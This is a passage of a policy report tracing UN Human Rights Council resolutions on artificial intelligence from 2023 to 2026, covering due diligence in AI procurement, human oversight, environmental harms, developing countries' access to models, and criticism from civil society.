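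The paragraph lists due diligence as a way to "assess, prevent and mitigate" harm, alongside impact assessments, human oversight, legal responsibility and remedies for victims. Its opening weakens all of these, because states only highlighted "the need to pay particular attention to" them and did not call on anyone to act on them.

Global Partners Digital, which gave the sponsors written comments during the negotiations, welcomed the text but regretted two omissions. States had not said explicitly that safeguards must be in place before a system is released, and they had rejected a call from ARTICLE 19 and other campaigners to halt or ban AI that is incompatible with human rights law. Campaigners instead got a sentence in the preamble about applications that "present an unacceptable risk". Global Partners Digital cited behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals as examples, but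 the text lists both only among uses that carry serious risks "when used without appropriate safeguards", which implies that safeguards could make them acceptable.

South Korea's ambassador, Yun Seong Deok, defended the resolution as a way to protect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI. Michele Taylor, the American ambassador, called it a step forward and liked that it recognised both harms and benefits. Her British colleague was more worried about governments that use technology to curtail free expression and peaceful assembly.

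China and India disassociated themselves from the consensus but did not ask for a vote. According to AFP, China's representative complained of "controversial content". AFP did not report India's reason. India had voted for the 2021 resolution, so it presumably objected to something the sponsors had added since then. Much of the new text was about AI.

### Due diligence for AI

The UN's Guiding Principles, which the Council endorsed in 2011, require states to protect people from abuses by companies, and companies to respect human rights. Victims must have a remedy. A company should avoid causing or contributing to harm, and should try to prevent harm linked to its products through a business partner, even if it didn't contribute to that harm. A firm that sells recruitment software therefore has some responsibility for what its customers do with it.

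OHCHR's B-Tech project advises technology companies on how to apply these principles. Its work on generative AI, which began in 2023, includes a taxonomy that describes the technology's harms as harms to human rights. This partly fills the gap in resolution 53/29. The Council's working group on business, a panel of independent experts, later cited the taxonomy when it warned that targeted advertising and the collection of consumer data can influence what people think. The group cited it again when discussing ways for users to ask a person to review an AI decision.

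That warning appears in the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025, A/HRC/59/53), which draws on more than 75 submissions. The report mainly covers "narrow AI", or systems built for a specific task, and organisations that buy AI but do not develop it. It gives particular attention to public agencies because people can rarely opt out of a public service. The Working Group found that officials had mostly examined the harm after it happened.

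A benefits agency that wants software to select claims for fraud checks should ask whether to use AI at all before it approaches any supplier. The Working Group wants states to prohibit the use of systems that cannot comply with human rights law. If the system can comply, the agency should assess its likely effects and consult claimants, especially those at greater risk, such as disabled people and minorities. During the pandemic, Nigeria used automated criteria for cash transfers, including whether a person owned a mobile phone and had a bank account. These criteria may have excluded people who needed the money, and talking to a few poor households would probably have revealed the problem. The agency also needs staff who can question a supplier's claims. Rwanda's national AI policy provides for training in procurement departments.

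The agency has most influence over the supplier while they are still negotiating. In its standard tender wording, Chile asks suppliers for statistical measures of fairness, bias analyses and additional data protection. The agency should also demand documents that explain what the system can do, where it fails and where its data came from. The Working Group advises companies to put transparency ahead of a supplier's trade secrets, especially where the risk to human rights is high, and the same reasoning applies to a public buyer. The Danish municipality of Helsingør is an example of checking too late. It had already bought Chromebooks and Google Workspace for all its primary schools when the data protection authority suspended their use in 2022 because of the risk that personal data would pass to Google.

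Once the software is running, the agency should list it in a public register, as Dutch government bodies have been able to do since 2022. It should tell claimants that it uses the software, and tell them again when the software affects their rights. Officials need to oversee the software's decisions, and independent auditors should check the software. The agency should repeat its assessment whenever the software or its use changes. A claimant who has lost money needs a complaints body with enough staff and power to provide a remedy. The Working Group also wants the agency to bear the burden of proof. This is one of its most demanding recommendations and one of its best, because a claimant cannot inspect the software, while the agency could have insisted on access in the contract.

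Some of this advice is harder to follow than it looks. The experts acknowledged that only a few large companies design and develop AI, so a small agency may have to accept the terms they offer. The experts also complained that authorities often use personal data without prior consent, but consent means little when people who refuse may lose their income. Public registers can also leave out the systems that matter most. European Union law exempts police and migration authorities from publishing details of their high-risk AI in a public database.

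A larger problem is that an assessment may not stop anything. The Working Group criticised the European Union's AI Act because an authority can complete the required assessment without encountering any clear red line. It asked governments to agree on prohibited uses, including real-time remote facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring. This goes further on facial recognition than OHCHR's 2021 report, which recommended only a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces. But the Working Group did not list fraud detection as a prohibited use, and it set no level of risk at which the benefits agency would have to abandon its purchase.

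### Resolution 59/11 and the problem of coordination

The survey of UN work that states had requested in 2023, document A/HRC/56/45, went before the Council at the start of July 2024. OHCHR had reviewed its own work and that of the Council, the Council's experts and the committees that monitor human rights treaties. The Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report* (2024) describes the survey as a bird's-eye view with "emblematic examples".

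A year later, Yun introduced the next resolution as a way to address the remaining gaps. He listed poor coordination, overlapping or even conflicting work, and too little implementation, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 31st meeting* (2025). The complaint is a little awkward for the sponsors, who had begun the series in 2019 to bring the subject together and had since added several more reports.

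Resolution 59/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), is largely about how the UN organises its work, whereas in 2023 states had concentrated on what an AI system should be like. States asked OHCHR to bring the relevant UN bodies together regularly and to hold a meeting where governments, companies, academics and campaigners could compare what had worked. They also asked for a study of the obligations of states and the responsibilities of companies across the life cycle of these technologies. The budget for this work was $107,200. The resolution also refers to the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that governments agreed in September 2024.

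On AI itself, the sponsors moved closer to what campaigners had wanted in 2023. Czechia's delegate welcomed a passage, borrowed from the General Assembly, that calls on stakeholders not to use AI applications that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. The Council had used similar words that April in its resolution on human rights defenders, but had addressed them to states. "Stakeholders" also includes companies, but they are no more likely than governments to admit that their own systems fit the description. The Czech delegate also welcomed the inclusion of the human rights-based approach "at least in the preamble", which suggests he would have liked it in the main text.

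Forty states had sponsored the draft, and another 21 had joined them by the time of the debate. Brazil's delegate warned that unregulated technology could help extremist movements and endanger elections, and he wanted governments to discuss regulation within the UN. Germany's delegate praised the sponsors for keeping the costs down. Chile's delegate said that companies should build human rights protection into their products from the start.

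China had abstained in 2021 and disassociated itself in 2023, but this time it joined the consensus. Its delegate still said that the paragraph on the meeting with outside groups did not clearly reflect the Council's rules on the participation of non-governmental organisations. He also objected to language that lacked consensus among states, though the record does not show which passages he meant. India and the United States were no longer members of the Council.

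On 18 June 2026, OHCHR published a study of states' obligations across the life cycle of AI systems. Due diligence is its central concept, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*. Less than four months later, the Council adopted resolution 63/15, its first on AI alone.

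## The 2026 resolution on artificial intelligence

On 17 June 2026, the day before OHCHR published its study of AI, the Council held a debate with Irene Khan, its special rapporteur on freedom of expression. Khan's report, *Freedom of expression in new frontiers* (A/HRC/62/67), is about governing online speech in the age of AI. According to GICJ, she warned about the rapid expansion of AI and surveillance technology, and about the growing concentration of power.

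At the same session, states addressed generative AI in a resolution on disinformation. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*, they noted that it lets people produce and spread convincing falsehoods at unprecedented speed and scale. They also accepted that AI can help counter disinformation if its use complies with human rights law. That condition matters because software that removes false posts can also remove true ones that embarrass officials. The sponsors' draft, A/HRC/62/L.9 (UN Human Rights Council, 2026), cites a General Assembly resolution of March 2024 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

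Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, was far more alarmed. When the Council's next session opened on 7 September, he told states that advanced AI, left unchecked, could pose "an existential risk to humanity". Third World Network's *Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief* (2026) quotes his call for "cast-iron guarantees" on safety and security "before it is too late". He planned to write to AI companies, and he also wanted red lines and independent verification. Without verification, governments would have to rely on companies' own assurances that their systems stayed within the red lines.

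### Bangladesh and its partners

By then, Bangladesh had spent weeks preparing a resolution on AI. Its mission in Geneva presented the plan at a pre-session meeting in August on behalf of a core group that also included Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal, according to a release carried by the news site bdnews24 (2026). The Council adopted the text without a vote on 6 October as resolution 63/15, *Implications of artificial intelligence for the promotion and protection of human rights*.

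Velez (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, written for the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, describes the sponsors as states of the global South. This fits six of the eight, but Austria and Greece belong to the European Union. Austria has helped to lead Council resolutions on military technology, privacy, digital technologies and now AI. It is also the only country in both Bangladesh's core group and the core group behind South Korea's 2023 resolution.

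The wider support also came from different regions than in 2025. In *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, published by the Institute for Ethics in AI, Yuval Shany, a law professor and fellow at Oxford, counts 13 co-sponsors from four UN regions. The eight drafters already cover four of the UN's five regional groups, so the missing one seems to be Eastern Europe. The UN Human Rights Council listed 40 sponsors on South Korea's 2025 draft, of which 14 were from Eastern Europe and only one, Morocco, was from Africa.

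Both core groups say they want balance. Bangladesh's mission described its approach as centred on human rights and covering both AI's potential for development and innovation and its risks. South Korea has said much the same about its own series. But South Korea makes and exports digital technology, and its 2023 resolution was mostly about how AI systems should treat the people they affect. Most of Bangladesh's partners buy their AI from abroad, so they have more reason to ask whether they will get access to it and on whose terms.

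Velez calls 63/15 the first Council resolution to focus on the specific impact of AI. AFP had used similar words about South Korea's 2023 text, which focused on AI but also covered digital technology in general. Shany draws the same distinction, calling 63/15 the first detailed resolution to deal only with the human rights effects of AI systems.

### The law that applies and what states should do

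The resolution has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. The first operative paragraphs reaffirm that AI can help and harm human rights, and that international law applies to its design, development, deployment, use and governance. Shany suggests that international law here may include human rights law, the principles on business, the laws of war and the principles of the UN Charter. If it includes the laws of war, the paragraph covers military AI, which several governments wanted to keep away from the Council in 2022.

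Agreeing that human rights law applies to AI is easier than deciding what it requires in practice. The law forbids employers to discriminate, for example, but it does not specify how large a gap between men's and women's success rates proves that recruitment software is biased. OHCHR had made a related complaint in its June study, where it found that states' obligations on AI had received comparatively little attention and urgently needed clarification, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

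Resolution 63/15 only slightly clarifies what states should do about AI. States should consider human rights when they write their own rules on AI, and take "appropriate measures" against harm. They should promote access to information about AI systems and let other states take part in discussions of regulation. Their measures should also reflect national contexts and capacities. That is reasonable for Nepal, which cannot be expected to build a regulator on the European Union's scale, but a rich government could use the same wording to justify not having a regulator.

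The Swiss news agency ATS gave a much stronger account. Its report, published on the website of the regional broadcaster La Télé as *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), said that any application that does not respect human rights must be banned. This would be a remarkable change, since governments had kept the word "ban" out of the Council's main texts on AI since OHCHR first proposed a ban in 2021. However, the agency did not quote the resolution, and "banned" is probably its shorthand for something milder.

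The most likely model is the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution, which calls on states and others to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. The Council had already borrowed from that passage in 2025. ARTICLE 19 published a civil society response pointing out that the Assembly's text had no enforcement mechanism. Council resolutions have none either, so even if 63/15 contained the word "ban", a product would stay legal until a government or parliament acted against it.

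### Oversight and remedies

ATS also reported that a human being must check every decision in which AI plays a part. Taken literally, this would include decisions made by spam filters. In the preamble, states used the more flexible phrase "meaningful human oversight" and wrote that "human dignity and human agency should remain central" at every stage from design to governance.

Oversight is a weaker requirement than the "meaningful human control" that sponsors dropped from the 2022 resolution on military technology. A manager who reviews a sample of decisions each month oversees the software without controlling any single result. But the word "meaningful" should at least exclude an official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day without opening the files.

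In the same passage, states listed transparency, explainability, accountability, appropriate safeguards and access to effective remedies. An explanation alone does not provide a remedy. If a bank uses software to refuse a woman a loan, she may learn the reason, but the bank may still blame the developer while the developer blames the bank's data. ATS reports that states want responsibility established, which would help her, though somebody still has to decide how to divide it between the bank and the developer.

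States also recommended human rights due diligence and impact assessments, both of which the Council had encouraged in its 2023 privacy resolution.

### Environmental harm

The preamble mentions positive effects on health, education, research, access to information and development. It also mentions risks to rights including privacy, free expression, participation in public affairs and freedom from discrimination, and states also referred to violence and decent labour standards. These dangers are all more familiar than the one Türk had described a month earlier.

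States also recognised that AI can harm people's enjoyment of a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. Unlike most of the AI harms the Council had discussed, this one can affect people who have no contact with the software. If a data centre draws so much water that a nearby village runs short, the villagers suffer even if every decision the AI makes is fair. An assessment of the system's outputs alone would miss this harm. Buyers would have to ask where the system runs and what it consumes, and a supplier may refuse to tell a small public agency.

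A group of civil society organisations welcomed this recognition in a joint assessment of the session, ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), and want the core group to address AI's environmental harms in more depth. They also welcomed the attention to economic, social and cultural rights, such as the rights to work, health and education.

### Developing countries' access to AI

The sponsors' priorities are clearest in the passages on access. States acknowledged that AI adoption has been uneven between and within countries, and that a few actors do most of the development and hold most of the wealth it creates. Velez singles out the resolution's insistence that technical capacity should not remain concentrated in this way. The preamble calls for training, shared knowledge, technology transfer and access to open models, so that developing countries can participate fully in decisions about AI. According to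 ATS, the resolution also says states, the UN and others should support digital public goods, particularly through access to digital infrastructure.

The developer of an open model allows others to download and run it. A health ministry could install one on its own servers, keep patients' records in the country and adapt the model to local needs. It would not depend on a foreign company that might raise its prices or withdraw the service. But the ministry would still need chips, electricity and engineers, so access to models is of little use without access to infrastructure.

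The resolution's preamble refers to "low-resource languages", which have too little digital text to train a model well. A medical chatbot that gives sound advice in English may give poor advice in such a language, and the patient has no easy way to tell. Companies have little commercial reason to fix this if the language's speakers are few or poor.

Wider access brings risks that make it harder to provide the guarantees Türk demanded. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it, and a capable user can often remove the safeguards. Police in the ministry's own government could also use the same technology to search private messages. There is still a case for access, because leaving the strongest systems with a handful of companies and governments is also dangerous. But access and protection need to be negotiated together, and the sponsors have so far been more specific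 about access.

### The critics and the case for balance

Shany called the resolution "a welcome development" but said it "falls short in several ways". The civil society groups also welcomed it, but regretted that states had not dealt sufficiently with AI-enabled surveillance or freedom of assembly and association. They warned that governments' use of AI for surveillance and control was already a threat.

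This is their best criticism, because the Council had done better before. In 2021 states named peaceful assembly among the rights that digital technology could endanger. In April 2025 they called for an end to biometric mass surveillance by both public and private actors. A government official who reads only the 2026 resolution, as the Council's main text on AI, could easily miss both points. The criticism would also make little sense if the resolution really banned every use of AI that violates human rights.

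The 2026 resolution covers AI in general but says less about assembly than a resolution on digital technologies did five years earlier. There are fair tactical arguments for the text, but they do not explain this difference. The sponsors wanted a balanced text, and they can say that the preamble already mentions privacy and profiling and that the Council has a separate series of resolutions on privacy. Strong language on surveillance might also have broken the consensus, since China and several other states had disassociated themselves from the 2025 resolution on human rights defenders.

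The groups also wanted stronger language on how AI amplifies harm to historically marginalised people. The sponsors have a better answer to this criticism, since the preamble refers to people in vulnerable and marginalised situations, especially children and victims of racism. ATS reports that the Council also adopted by consensus a separate resolution on the rights of women and girls in digital technology, which tells states to prevent sexist violence that such tools make easier. But mentioning a group does not explain how the harm comes about. OHCHR's June study had partly explained this, describing how large-scale data processing can embed structural discrimination and cause harms that build up across a whole group.

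Balance also makes practical sense, because some of the benefits are real and governments want them. According to the Swiss government's summary of the session, reproduced in *The impact of AI on human rights* (Ziegler, 2026), AI could make a major difference in transitional justice, the work of dealing with past atrocities. Investigators might, for instance, use it to search archives too large for any team to read. A resolution that listed only dangers would have been less useful to them and less appealing to governments that have barely begun to use AI.

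### Follow-up in 2027 and the shortage of money

The Council will hold a discussion on AI in June 2027, before it receives OHCHR's report, which is due about a year after the resolution's adoption. This order is slightly awkward, but OHCHR can draw on what states say in the discussion. Geneva will also host a world summit on AI that June, where governments are due to discuss regulation, so diplomats could carry ideas between the two meetings.

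Whether OHCHR delivers on time depends partly on money. In June 2025 Türk told the Council's president that his office could not carry out certain activities in 2025 or 2026 because of the UN's financial crisis. The Council expressed its concern in a formal decision, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session* (2025). Hiring restrictions have also slowed a commission of inquiry into abuses in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Council ordered the inquiry in February 2025, but the commission first visited the country in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*. A report on AI needs far fewer staff than a war crimes investigation, so a delay of that length is unlikely, though OHCHR's 2021 report on AI and privacy was a year late.

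The special procedures have also lost some of their reporting. In its August briefing, also titled *HRC63* (2026), ISHR expects them to send 17 fewer reports to the General Assembly over three years: five fewer in 2026, seven in 2027 and five in 2028. The cuts have affected about one in four of the thematic experts who report there. States from the Western European and Others Group led the reductions, often with governments from other regions.

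These cuts give experts fewer chances to raise a problem before all the UN's members, though they do not affect OHCHR's AI report or the experts' reports to the Council itself. More than 72 per cent of the lost thematic reporting concerned civil and political rights or specific groups, such as children, disabled people and human rights defenders. Campaigners found the AI resolution too weak in much the same areas.
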